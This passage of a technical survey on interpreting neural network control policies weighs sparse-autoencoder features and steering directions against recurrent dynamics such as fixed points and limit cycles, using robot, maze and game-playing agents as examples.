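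Suppose a layer with two units has to track three things: a cup in view (A), an open drawer (B) and a lid in the gripper (C). Each is 1 when present and 0 otherwise. The network can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

The activations are the sum of the directions for whatever is present, so

h1 = A − 0.5B − 0.5C and h2 = 0.87B − 0.87C.

To read one of the three, the next layer takes the value along its direction and turns negative results into zero.

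| Present | Activations | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one thing is present but poor when several are. If each of the three things is present on 5 per cent of steps, independently of the others, two or more are present together on only 0.7 per cent of steps. If each is present on half of the steps, two or more are present together half the time, which makes the arrangement useless.

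Ablation gives a confusing picture of this layer. With h2 set to zero, an open drawer and a lid in the gripper both produce the activations (−0.5, 0), so the next layer receives the same input for both. With h1 set to zero, the cup's reading falls to zero and the other two fall to 0.75. Neither unit's role can be described in one sentence, although the layer as a whole is simple.

The argument depends on a shortage of units. Four numbers describe the cart and pole, so a layer of 400 units has enough units to represent each number separately. A shortage is more plausible in a robot policy that works from camera images and written instructions, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument for policies of that kind.

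### Ways of finding a direction

In 2020, researchers used matrix factorisation to find directions in a policy for CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. For one convolutional layer, they calculated how much each channel at each position raised or lowered the network's estimate of its chance of success. They arranged these numbers in a table V with one column per channel, listing the positive and negative contributions separately, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables without negative entries:

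V ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a direction across the channels, and W gives the strength of each direction at each position. Some of the directions corresponded to buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving left.

The researchers then edited the next layer's weights so that it no longer received the buzzsaw direction. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while other failures hardly changed. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network hit them on 32.2 per cent of levels, so the edit must have left the agent with other ways of detecting them. Each direction also lay close to a single channel, so removing the direction was nearly the same as removing that channel, which makes the result weaker support for the direction view than it seems.

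Linear probes are a second method. A probe's coefficients form a direction, and a researcher can read a quantity along it or push the activations along it. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, applies this method to robot policies. A probe can only find quantities that someone has labelled, and its direction isn't always the best one. In the Sokoban network, editing single path channels redirected the agent more reliably than probes did.

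A steering vector is the average activation in one kind of situation minus the average in another, such as fast movements minus slow ones. The experimenter adds a multiple of this vector to the activations while the policy runs and checks whether the robot speeds up.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels or a chosen contrast. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to copy a layer's activations by way of a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder turns the activations x into a strength for each feature,

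z = ReLU(Wx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = b′ + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₘuₘ,

where each u is a direction of length 1. W, b, b′ and the directions are all learned, by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second term penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

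The example with three quantities shows why the penalty on feature strengths helps. When only the drawer is open, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from one feature along b, at a strength of 1, or from two features along the units' own axes, at strengths of 0.5 and 0.87. Both options reconstruct the activations exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 1.37λ for the second, so training favours the direction that the network uses. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

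### Robot arms

Most of the recent evidence concerns vision-language-action models, which are policy networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. They learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, so they are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning produces.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained autoencoders on two such policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA. They judged a feature interpretable if its activity consistently matched a recognisable event or scene, and 95 of 120 randomly chosen features met this standard. One feature in π0.5 was active when the gripper was above an object it was about to grasp. When the researchers added this feature's direction throughout an episode, the robot went to the object and hovered over it without picking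 it up. Another feature was active while the robot carried an object to its destination, and adding its direction made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Each of these two features had the same effect in all three simulated tasks on which the researchers tried it.

These features were unusually good. Using a classifier based on 30 hand-labelled examples, Swann and colleagues estimated that 98 per cent of the features in the same layer were memorised, meaning that they responded to particular demonstrations or scenes. In a version of π0.5 trained on more varied demonstrations, the figure was 95 per cent. More varied training also seemed to help in CoinRun, where two researchers rated 4 to 53 per cent of features as interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 70 to 96 per cent in agents trained on 100,000.

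Ahmed and colleagues attribute the high share of memorised features to the method used by Swann and colleagues, who averaged all the activation vectors for a camera frame into one before training the autoencoder. This mixes the scene, the instruction and the coming movement, so Ahmed and colleagues kept the vectors separate. They also replaced human judgement with a rule that a feature could keep a name such as "gripper about to close" only if the name was correct at least 90 per cent of the time in new episodes. Many features in OpenVLA passed, even on a task that the researchers had held back, but no single neuron, raw coordinate or random direction did.

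This is the clearest support for the direction view in a policy, because the same test was applied to both units and directions, but it isn't equally strong everywhere. π0.5 and a third policy, LingBot-VLA, have a separate part called the action expert that produces the movements, and some raw coordinates there did qualify for movement names. The autoencoder's advantage was largest for the state of the robot and its surroundings.

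Ahmed and colleagues then fixed one feature at a time at a high value. For 12 of 14 movement features in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps on which the arm moved as the feature's name described from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent, while random directions had little effect. In π0.5 the arm responded just as reliably but in the opposite direction. Raising the feature for movement along +x cut the share of steps with that movement from 36 to 6 per cent. The researchers attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions and say that the name still identifies the right quantity, but using the name to steer the arm would move it the wrong way.

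Results from removing features are similarly uneven. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features whose activity changed at recurring moments such as a grasp or a release. They set these features to zero one at a time and compared the robot's success rate with its rate when they zeroed randomly chosen features instead. The table shows averages over the features tested.

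| Part of the policy | Normal success | Event feature zeroed | Random feature zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, three features caused nearly all of the drop. In the action expert, zeroing features that were merely very active throughout the task was just as damaging, so the collapse is weak evidence of what the event features do. Gentler changes were more informative. Multiplying one action-expert feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and it still completed every trial. Another feature, from the random sample, added 6.1 cm.

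Jin and colleagues also tested each list of features as a whole, by replacing the policy's activations with the autoencoder's copy. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the copy captured 99.9 per cent of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. OpenVLA outputs each movement as one of 256 discrete steps, and they think that small errors in the copy changed these outputs and left the arm stalled. π0.5, which outputs continuous movements, kept a success rate of at least 95 per cent. A list of features can account for almost all of a layer's activity and still leave out something that the policy needs, as in the two-unit example, where the action lay along a direction with less than 3 per cent of the variance.

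Single neurons can steer these robots too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) switched on groups of 10 or 20 OpenVLA neurons whose output vectors corresponded to words such as "fast" or "slow" in the model's vocabulary. The "fast" groups moved the arm 28 per cent further than the "slow" groups on average, although the effect ranged from slightly negative to very large.

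This doesn't contradict the finding that no neuron in OpenVLA qualified for a name. Ahmed and colleagues named neurons by when they are active, whereas Häon and colleagues named them by what they add to the residual stream. A neuron may reliably speed up the arm and still be active in many unrelated situations. The result also fits both the single-unit and the joint-activity view. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, so switching on 20 of them adds their combined vector, which is a direction.

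### A self-driving planner and a rule-learning agent

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained on recorded driving to plan a car's path from one front camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go straight, left or right. They grouped autoencoder features that tended to be active together and found four clusters. The most active cluster in a scene predicted the instruction with 98.3 per cent accuracy, although the clustering method did not use the instructions.

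That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction is one of the network's inputs and the features only had to preserve it. Most scenes were also straight driving. The accuracies for straight, left and right were 99.8, 92.9 and 86.4 per cent, which average 98.3 only if between 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes were straight. Always answering "straight" would have been correct for that share of scenes.

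Their comparison of two kinds of intervention is a more demanding test. They edited camera images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded how each feature responded. Separately, they amplified each feature and measured the change in braking. If a feature carries the reason to stop, the two results should agree. They agreed in sign for 61 per cent of interventions, compared with about half expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.17. The tests were also open-loop, meaning the planned path never affected the next camera images.

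The rule-learning agent in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) was trained first on example moves and then by reinforcement learning. It has to sort nine objects into four buckets according to one of two hidden rules. Every shape goes to a different bucket under each rule. Circles, for example, go to bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The only feedback the agent gets is whether each move is accepted. It often tries one rule first and switches after a rejection.

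Some features matched parts of this strategy. One was active at the start of episodes in which the agent sent a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time, as expected of a guess between two rules. Tan and colleagues had added a third term to the autoencoder's objective, which penalised errors in predicting the agent's preferences among actions from the features, so features that track the chosen bucket are partly a product of the method. They were also imprecise, since the agent chose a bucket only 51 per cent of the time when any of the features selected for it was active. The paper reports no steering, so it shows that the features are associated with the agent's choices but not whether the agent uses them.

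### Maze agents

In 2023, researchers studied a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. They identified a few "cheese channels" and could redirect the agent by changing them one at a time. They also used steering vectors to steer the agent towards or away from the cheese. This work helped to inspire similar experiments on language models.

An agent with several goals was organised differently. A 2026 experiment used a convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. The researchers swapped the object at the end of a corridor while keeping the agent's moves the same. The same channels responded to all the objects, at different levels, although the researchers had expected different channels to respond to different objects.

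They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, where it could go straight to any of the four objects. Normally it took the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials. When they added 4.8 to every unit in one layer, it took the green key first in 94 per cent. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent. Steering vectors aimed at a particular object, like those in the cheese experiment, had much less effect.

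The explanation seems to lie in how the network tracks its progress. Strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a constant to every unit therefore makes an early stage of the game look like a later one, when the green key is next. The researchers can't explain why subtracting a constant leads to the red key.

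Adding the same number to every unit moves the activations along a direction, the one whose coefficients are all equal. In that sense the result supports the direction view, and single units with separate roles would not easily explain it. But the result conflicts with the usual assumption that moving further along a direction strengthens the same effect. Here, moving along one direction led to the red, blue or green key, depending on the distance. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on two layers and found no separate feature for each key.

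Following average activations over whole episodes revealed the pattern, which a snapshot of one moment would not have shown. Time also matters in recurrent policies, where some directions are informative because they line up with a limit cycle, a closed loop of states to which the network returns after a small disturbance.

### Are the features really the network's own?

One objection to sparse autoencoders is that their features depend on the autoencoder as well as the network. In the example with three quantities, a cup and an open drawer together give the activations (0.5, 0.87). The features for the cup and the drawer reconstruct this point with a total strength of 2, but a fourth feature in the direction of this point needs a strength of only 1. If the two often occur together, the penalty on total strength favours a separate feature for the pair. Similarly, a large dictionary of features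 can split "gripper closing" into one feature for closing on a bowl and another for closing on a mug. The number of concepts a researcher finds therefore depends partly on how many features the autoencoder has.

Ahmed and colleagues trained two autoencoders on OpenVLA from different random starting points. The two shared 81 to 83 per cent of their named features, so most of these features are not accidents of training. This doesn't rule out splitting, because two autoencoders of the same size could split features in the same way.

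Features may also fail to transfer to new situations, as the memorised ones do. Testing a feature's name on new episodes shows whether the name still fits, but not whether steering with the feature will change the robot's behaviour as expected. Swann and colleagues found that steering with many clearly interpretable features had little effect on the robot, or an unpredictable one.

### Steering through an unused pathway

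Even when steering works perfectly, the direction may not be one that the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h2 + h3.

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero, so only the third unit affects the output.

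We can now intervene on the direction that combines the first two units equally. When the input is 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1). Replacing the value along this direction with the value it would have for an input of 5 adds 2 to each of the first two units and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The intervention seems to show that the direction carries the input to the output, but neither of its units contributes to the output in normal operation. The intervention took information from the first unit and sent it through the second, along a pathway that the network never uses.

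Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, a small language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. They searched one layer for the direction that best changed the model's answer when they copied in the value from a sentence with the names in the other order. Copying along this direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. Copying the whole layer's activations, which should do at least as much if the layer carries this information, made the preference 8 per cent stronger. When they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent.

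The illusion can easily arise in this kind of layer, which has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. The residual stream was less prone to the illusion. A direction there reversed the model's preference, and did so almost as strongly without its disconnected part.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical examples are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of the first point in their original paper. With different axes for the three hidden units, the suspect direction becomes the working one and the other two become the idle pair. They add that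 in a real transformer such a change would have to mix activations from different components, which makes it much less natural.

Whoever is right about the definition, the checks used on GPT-2 are also useful for policies. Ahmed and colleagues compared their features with random directions, which shows that the effect on the robot arm is specific to the feature, but not that the policy moves the arm through that pathway when nobody intervenes. Copying the whole layer's activations from another episode would test that better.

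The size of an intervention matters too. When the researchers redirected the key-collecting agent by changing one channel at a single position, most successful changes needed values more extreme than 99.9 per cent of those that occur normally. Their best evidence came from a milder intervention, in which they set the activations in three arms of the cross-shaped maze to zero, a value the network often produces itself. The agent went to the remaining arm every time.

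## The case for the path of the whole network's activity over time

A direction summarises a network's state at one moment. The path view explains behaviour by how that state changes over time, including which states the network settles into and how it recovers from a disturbance. Because this view treats joint activity as a coordinated sequence, evidence for it has to show that the order of the states matters, not just their positions in activation space.

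### From population vectors to moving states

The view comes from research on how brains control movement. In the 1980s, neuroscientists found that many cells in a monkey's motor cortex fire most for one preferred direction of arm movement but also respond to neighbouring directions. No single cell reveals the direction precisely. The population vector does better, by adding up the cells' preferred directions weighted by their firing:

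population vector = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … + rₙdₙ,

where r is a cell's firing rate and d is an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction. If a cell that prefers "right" fires 10 times and a cell that prefers "up" fires 30 times, the vector is (10, 30), which points about 72 degrees above the horizontal.

This summed code describes a single moment and doesn't explain how one pattern of firing leads to the next. Later work therefore treats the whole population as a dynamical system, in which a rule turns the present state and input into the next state. The broader approach of taking the population as the basic unit of computation is called the population doctrine, in contrast to Barlow's neuron doctrine. *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) adopts it for artificial agents, citing reviews by Saxena and Cunningham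 and by Ebitz and Hayden.

### Fixed points

If a recurrent network's input stays constant, its next state depends only on its present state h, by a rule we can call F. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, so that F(h) = h. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed that such points, together with the behaviour of the network near them, can reveal how a recurrent network computes. To find them, one minimises

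q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖².

The state moves a distance of ‖F(h) − h‖ in one step, so q is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state moves slowly. The search starts from many states and gradually adjusts the activations of each to lower q, without changing the network's weights.

The second step is to find out what happens to states near the fixed point. The Jacobian is a table of numbers in which the entry for units i and j is the effect of a small change in unit j on unit i one step later. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which small deviations grow or shrink along particular directions in the space of unit activities. A deviation with an eigenvalue of 0.5 halves at every step, and one with an eigenvalue of 1.1 grows by 10 per cent. If the eigenvalue is complex, the deviation also rotates. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, nearby states converge on the fixed point, which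 makes it an attractor. If some are larger and some smaller, the fixed point is a saddle, which states approach along some directions and leave along others.

A one-unit network with the rule "next h = tanh(2h)" shows how this analysis can explain memory. It has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96, and its Jacobian is the slope of the rule. The slope is 2 at zero, so small deviations from zero double at each step. It is 0.17 at the other two points, so small deviations from them shrink to about a sixth. The unit ends up near 0.96 from any positive start and near −0.96 from any negative one. It therefore stores one bit. A disturbance that lowers the activation from 0.96 to 0.2 soon fades, but one that lowers it to −0.1 flips the bit. In a larger network, the same analysis can find a memory that no single unit holds.

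### Including the environment

A policy's input doesn't stay constant, because each action changes the next observation. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, show how misleading it can be to leave this out. They trained a recurrent network of 100 units to bring a sliding mass to rest at position zero. The rules of the environment are

new position = position + velocity,
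new velocity = velocity + push.

The network observed only the position. Early in training, it learned to push the mass back toward zero with a force of k times its distance from zero. The network's recurrent connections still had almost no effect, so the network by itself was stable, and its activity would have died away at once without input. But the eigenvalues of the network and the mass together were 1 ± i√k. Their magnitude is √(1 + k), which is above 1 for any positive k, so the mass swings further and further out. With k = 0.04, the swings grow to about 2.7 times their original size over a 50-step episode.

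The error then plateaued while the network learned to infer the velocity from past positions. The plateau ended when the largest eigenvalues of the joint system fell below 1 in magnitude. The network's own eigenvalues alone would not have explained this change.

Ger and Barak also trained an identical network without the environment, to copy a trained network's responses to random inputs. It ended up with a similar policy, but partway through training it performed much worse with the real mass before recovering. The copying error barely reflected the decline or the recovery. Ger and Barak's equations assume linear units and simple recurrent connections, but they found similar stages in nonlinear networks and in a more realistic movement task.

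### Loops in recurrent policies

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) provides the broadest evidence for the path view in policies. Li, Wu and colleagues studied ordinary recurrent networks; gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn how much of their memory to keep at each step; and Mamba, a more recent design. The tasks were mazes on a 10 by 10 grid and Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that includes CoinRun. They trained some policies with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and others with evolution strategies, which test many random changes to the weights and move towards those that work best.

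The agent in the maze sees only the 3 by 3 area around it, and it makes several attempts at the same maze. When it reaches the goal, the environment returns it to the start, but its memory carries over, so it explores at first and later repeats a short route.

Like Ger and Barak, Li and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as one system, with a joint state made up of the network's activations and the state of the game. To measure stability, they run two copies of this system that differ by a tiny disturbance and track the distance between them. The measure is the average growth rate of this distance over K steps, which works out as

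λ = (1/K) × ln(distance at the end / distance at the start).

A negative λ means that the two runs converge, and a positive λ means that they drift apart. K was 1,000, so a λ of −0.01 would mean that the distance between the runs shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its initial value. The values of λ clustered below zero in trained policies and were positive in networks with random weights.

A network that settled into a single unchanging state would also have a negative λ, so a negative λ doesn't establish that there is a loop. Following the activations through a whole episode, once the agent has settled on a route, gives better evidence. In the loops that Li and colleagues examined in detail, the state returned to within about 0.00001 of its starting point, measured across all the units and not just on a two-dimensional plot. They found such loops with all three network designs and both training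 methods.

These loops are called limit cycles because the activity usually returned to them after a disturbance. Recovery took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where the agent has no short route to repeat because it has to keep reacting to moving enemies or fish.

### Do the resets produce the loops?

Every time the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start of the same maze. If it keeps taking the same route, it receives the same observations in the same order, so the environment gives the network a repeating input.

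Li and colleagues prove that a network's activity settles into a loop if its input repeats every T steps and each update brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. Two copies of the network with different memories then become more alike with every episode, until both follow the same loop. With a factor of 0.95 and episodes of 50 steps, about 8 per cent of the original difference is left after one episode and about 0.05 per cent after three. The proof applies to any network that meets these conditions, trained or not. A loop may therefore be evidence only that the agent repeats itself and that its old memories fade.

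They reply that resets make loops possible but don't guarantee a loop that can sustain itself. The network keeps its memory when the environment resets, and a loop can last only if it produces the same actions that led to its observations. To test this, they started a trained GRU from 100,000 random states and fed it one recorded sequence of observations over and over. Most of the loops that formed were "ghost orbits", which would have produced the wrong actions. Only a few tight clusters of loops produced the right actions, and networks with random weights had no such clusters.

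This shows that an outside rhythm isn't enough for competent behaviour, and that the same observations can lead to different loops depending on the network's earlier state, so memory affects which loop forms. But it doesn't show that the loops would form without resets. The failure of the random networks is also weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect an untrained network to choose the right actions. Li and colleagues did not test tasks without episodes, and they acknowledge that policies in such tasks might settle into fixed points or behave chaotically.

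### Where the loops lie

Li and colleagues next asked whether similar routes have similar loops. They turned each route into a picture of the maze that is brightest along the route and fades with distance from it. They summarised each loop by its centre, the average of its states. They then compared thousands of pictures and centres using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of units and the weighted combination of picture squares that correlate most strongly with each other, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

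The first ten correlations were all above 0.7 in every combination of task, training method and network tested. Distances between loops also correlated with distances between routes, at 0.95 for a Mamba network in the mazes and 0.75 for a GRU in the game Jumper.

For comparison, they generated random states and adjusted each one so that an untrained network would choose the same action as the real agent. The correlations collapsed after the first three dimensions, so the actions alone cannot explain the match. But the control is weak. Its states are random apart from the action they produce, so their average over a route reflects little more than the shares of moves up, down, left and right. Because the four shares add up to 1, only three can vary independently, which probably explains the collapse after three dimensions. An untrained recurrent network that received the real agent's observations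 would be a harder test, because its average state would also depend on what the agent saw along the way.

Comparing loops by their centres is a bigger problem for the path view. A loop has the same centre whether the state travels round it clockwise or anticlockwise, or even visits the same states in a random order. The correlations are therefore compatible with the direction view, because they show that similar routes have loops in similar places but not that the shape of a loop or the order of its states matters.

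### Implanting a memory

Li and colleagues also tested whether the agent uses the aligned directions, but only for a GRU trained on mazes by evolution strategies. They started new episodes with the agent's memory set to a state from a settled loop. In some runs, they first replaced part of that state with random values.

| Memory at the start | Most common time to settle on the best route |
|---|---|
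| Empty | About 250 steps |
| State from a settled loop | About 50 steps |
| Same state, with only the top aligned directions kept | About 50 steps |
| Same state, with the top aligned directions randomised | About 250 steps |

The agent therefore relies on these directions for most of the route information it needs. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations.

The result less clearly supports the path view, because the implanted memory is one point on the loop. If the loop attracts nearby states, that would explain why the agent did well even when the other directions contained noise. But the result also fits a simpler account, in which a few directions store the route and the network uses them at each step. An experiment could distinguish these accounts by holding the agent's memory at the centre of the loop for a whole episode. If the agent still followed the route, the location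 of the loop would be enough to explain its behaviour.

### A walking robot with its loop switched off

Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023) came close to this test in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, with experiments on a simulated four-legged robot. The policy had a recurrent layer of 128 cells, whose state traced a smooth ellipse once per gait cycle as the robot walked. Episode resets can't explain this loop, because it follows the rhythm of the gait. When the robot walked faster, the loop grew larger but kept its shape. After a push, the state returned to its usual path within one or two gait cycles, although the paper shows this for only one robot.

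They also measured how tangled the path was, using a method from studies of monkeys:

Q(t) = the largest value, over all other times t′, of ‖ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)‖² / (‖x(t) − x(t′)‖² + ε).

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Q is high when the network passes through nearly the same state twice but moves off in different directions. A figure of eight is tangled at its crossing point, where the state alone doesn't determine the next direction. A network that relies on its own activity to keep moving should therefore have low tangling. The robot's recurrent layer was less tangled than its motor commands, as a monkey's motor cortex is less tangled than its muscle activity. However, the robot's loops ran in opposite directions for walking forwards and backwards, whereas activity in the monkeys' motor cortex rotated the same way when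 they pedalled in either direction.

*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (2024), a later study of the same kind of robot, fixed every recurrent unit at its average over the gait cycle, which held the state at the centre of the loop. The robot still walked, at 1.6 metres per second instead of 2. Sensory signals passing through the network were enough to keep the legs moving, so the loop was not necessary for walking. The paper calls cyclic activity in walking robots "unsurprising", since walking is cyclic.

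Recurrent activity was much more important for recovering from a hard push. The most robust policy nearly always recovered from a sideways push of 3.5 times the robot's weight at the start of the gait cycle. Fixing seven of the 128 memory cells at their averages reduced the recovery rate to 3 per cent. When the researchers chose cells at random, they had to fix nearly all of them to reduce recovery that much. This result is consistent with the path view, since fixing seven cells also distorts the path, but it fits an explanation based on a few important units at least as well.

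The best evidence that the loop affects walking comes from small nudges to the network's state. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) nudged the state in the direction of greatest variance. When the state was moving along that direction, the timing of the robot's steps shifted and stayed shifted. When the nudge was at right angles to the movement, it had almost no effect. This is expected of a limit cycle, where the state returns to the path after being pushed off it, but a push forwards or backwards along the path isn't corrected. If the network's activity merely followed the legs, signals from the legs should have corrected its timing.

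The same study compared the fixed points of two walking policies with the sensory input set to zero. The more robust policy had three fixed points, two attractors with a saddle between them. The more fragile one had seven, including four saddles, and kept stepping on the spot when commanded to stand still. The researchers link the extra saddles to poorer balance, but a comparison of two policies can't establish that. They also trained a policy without memory, which withstood pushes better than either recurrent policy when none of them had experienced pushes in training. Robust walking therefore doesn't require a loop in memory.

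### Searching for the source of a smell

The path of a network's activity over time is more likely to matter in tasks that need memory. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes* (2023), Singh and colleagues trained simulated flying agents to find the source of a smell carried by the wind. Each agent had a recurrent layer of 64 units and sensed only the wind and the strength of the smell at its own location. The smell arrived in separate puffs, so the agent had to remember when it had last detected one.

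Between five and eight directions accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the layer's activity. While the agent was following the smell, the activity moved through a funnel-shaped region. After about a second without the smell, the agent began to fly in spirals or swing from side to side, and its activity followed a loop. Four of the five agents analysed had both the funnel and the loop. The recurrent agents also found the source more often than agents that had no internal memory but received up to 12 time steps of past observations, especially when the wind changed direction.

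The objection about resets doesn't apply to the loop in lost agents, because that loop forms in the middle of an episode. In a steady wind with no smell, the agent's readings change only because the agent turns. The network and the agent's movements therefore produce the rhythm together.

Singh and colleagues searched for fixed points and found none, which they consider a notable difference from earlier work on recurrent networks. But a network of this type must have at least one fixed point for every constant input. The tanh function keeps all activations between −1 and 1, so the network's update maps a bounded box into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem any continuous map that does this has a fixed point. Either the search missed it or it covered only states near those the agent visits. Either way, fixed points explain less here than the loop and the funnel do.

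The eigenvalues still indicated how long the network's memories last. An eigenvalue of size |λ| below 1 corresponds to a memory that fades over about 1/|ln|λ|| time steps. In the 2021 version, the longest such memory in one agent lasted 56.5 steps, or about 2.3 seconds, and the next lasted 13 steps, or about half a second. This fits the finding that most of the task needs only short memories. But the researchers did not change any agent's activity, so the study shows which paths go with which behaviour, not whether the paths cause it.

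### Playing a path back

The most direct test of the path view is to impose a path on a network and see whether it produces the matching behaviour. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) tried this on a network controlling a simulated rat. The rat had learned four tasks, including one that required it to tap a ball twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. The network's core combined vision and body signals, and one or more policy layers produced the movements.

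Between the two taps, the units became most active one after another, and their peaks covered the whole interval. Merel and colleagues found that the order was much the same each time the rat repeated the behaviour. This check was needed because sorting units by the time of their peak can make even noise look like a sequence. In the policy layers, similar sequences also appeared when the rat ran in different tasks.

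Recording the average path of a layer's activity during a movement and writing it into the network at another time sometimes made the rat perform a spin that belonged to a different task. This worked more reliably in layers close to the motor output, and it depended on the rat's posture and what it was already doing. Playing back activity in the core rarely produced spins and more often produced sudden dashes.

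The partial success suggests that a path can cause a behaviour, but only from a suitable starting position, as one would expect if the explanation has to include the body. The experiment had no control for the order of the states. Playing the same states backwards or in a random order would have left the average activity unchanged, so if the rat had still spun, the path itself would not have been the cause.

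### Policies without memory

Many policies have no recurrent layer. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) call such networks static in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*. The fixed-point method can't be applied to a static network on its own, because no rule turns its present activations into its next ones. A small change to its activations at one time step changes only the action at that step, and any lasting effect comes through the environment. The network's activity can still form paths and loops, such as the two balancing paths in the 2020 cart-pole study, but these follow the path of the observations.

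What does carry over is the analysis of the network and its environment as one system. Suppose a static network controls the sliding mass and, unlike Ger and Barak's network, observes both position and velocity. It might learn the rule

push = −0.1 × position − 0.5 × velocity.

Both eigenvalues of the joint system then have magnitude √0.6, or about 0.77, so the swings shrink by roughly 23 per cent per step and the mass comes to rest. This explains the behaviour well and correctly predicts how the mass recovers from a knock. But the calculation uses only the two numbers in the rule, so networks with one hidden unit and with 400 would give the same result if both followed that rule. For a static policy, the joint path therefore can't be used to tell whether the push comes from single units or from many acting together.

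## What removing units one at a time or together can show

Ablation studies usually remove one unit at a time and take the drop in performance as a measure of what the unit does. This is reliable only if the damage from removing several units is the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Otherwise, single ablations can miss the most important parts of even a very small network.

### A Space Invaders player with 19 units

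In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a policy network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network compressed each frame of the game into six numbers, and the policy network received the numbers for two frames so that it could detect which way the shots were moving. The policy network had 12 input units, one hidden unit, six output units (one for each action) and 51 connections.

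The network scored 1,300 during evolution but averaged 337. Random play scores 148 on average and a human player 1,652. When the researchers fed the network noise instead of the game, its score fell to 175, so it had learned something, although it was a weak player.

They first removed one part at a time and had each damaged network play more than 8,000 games. Among the units, two of the inputs mattered most. Removing unit 0, which meant cutting all 11 of its connections, including one from the unit to itself, made almost no difference. But cutting only that self-connection ruined the agent's play and did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

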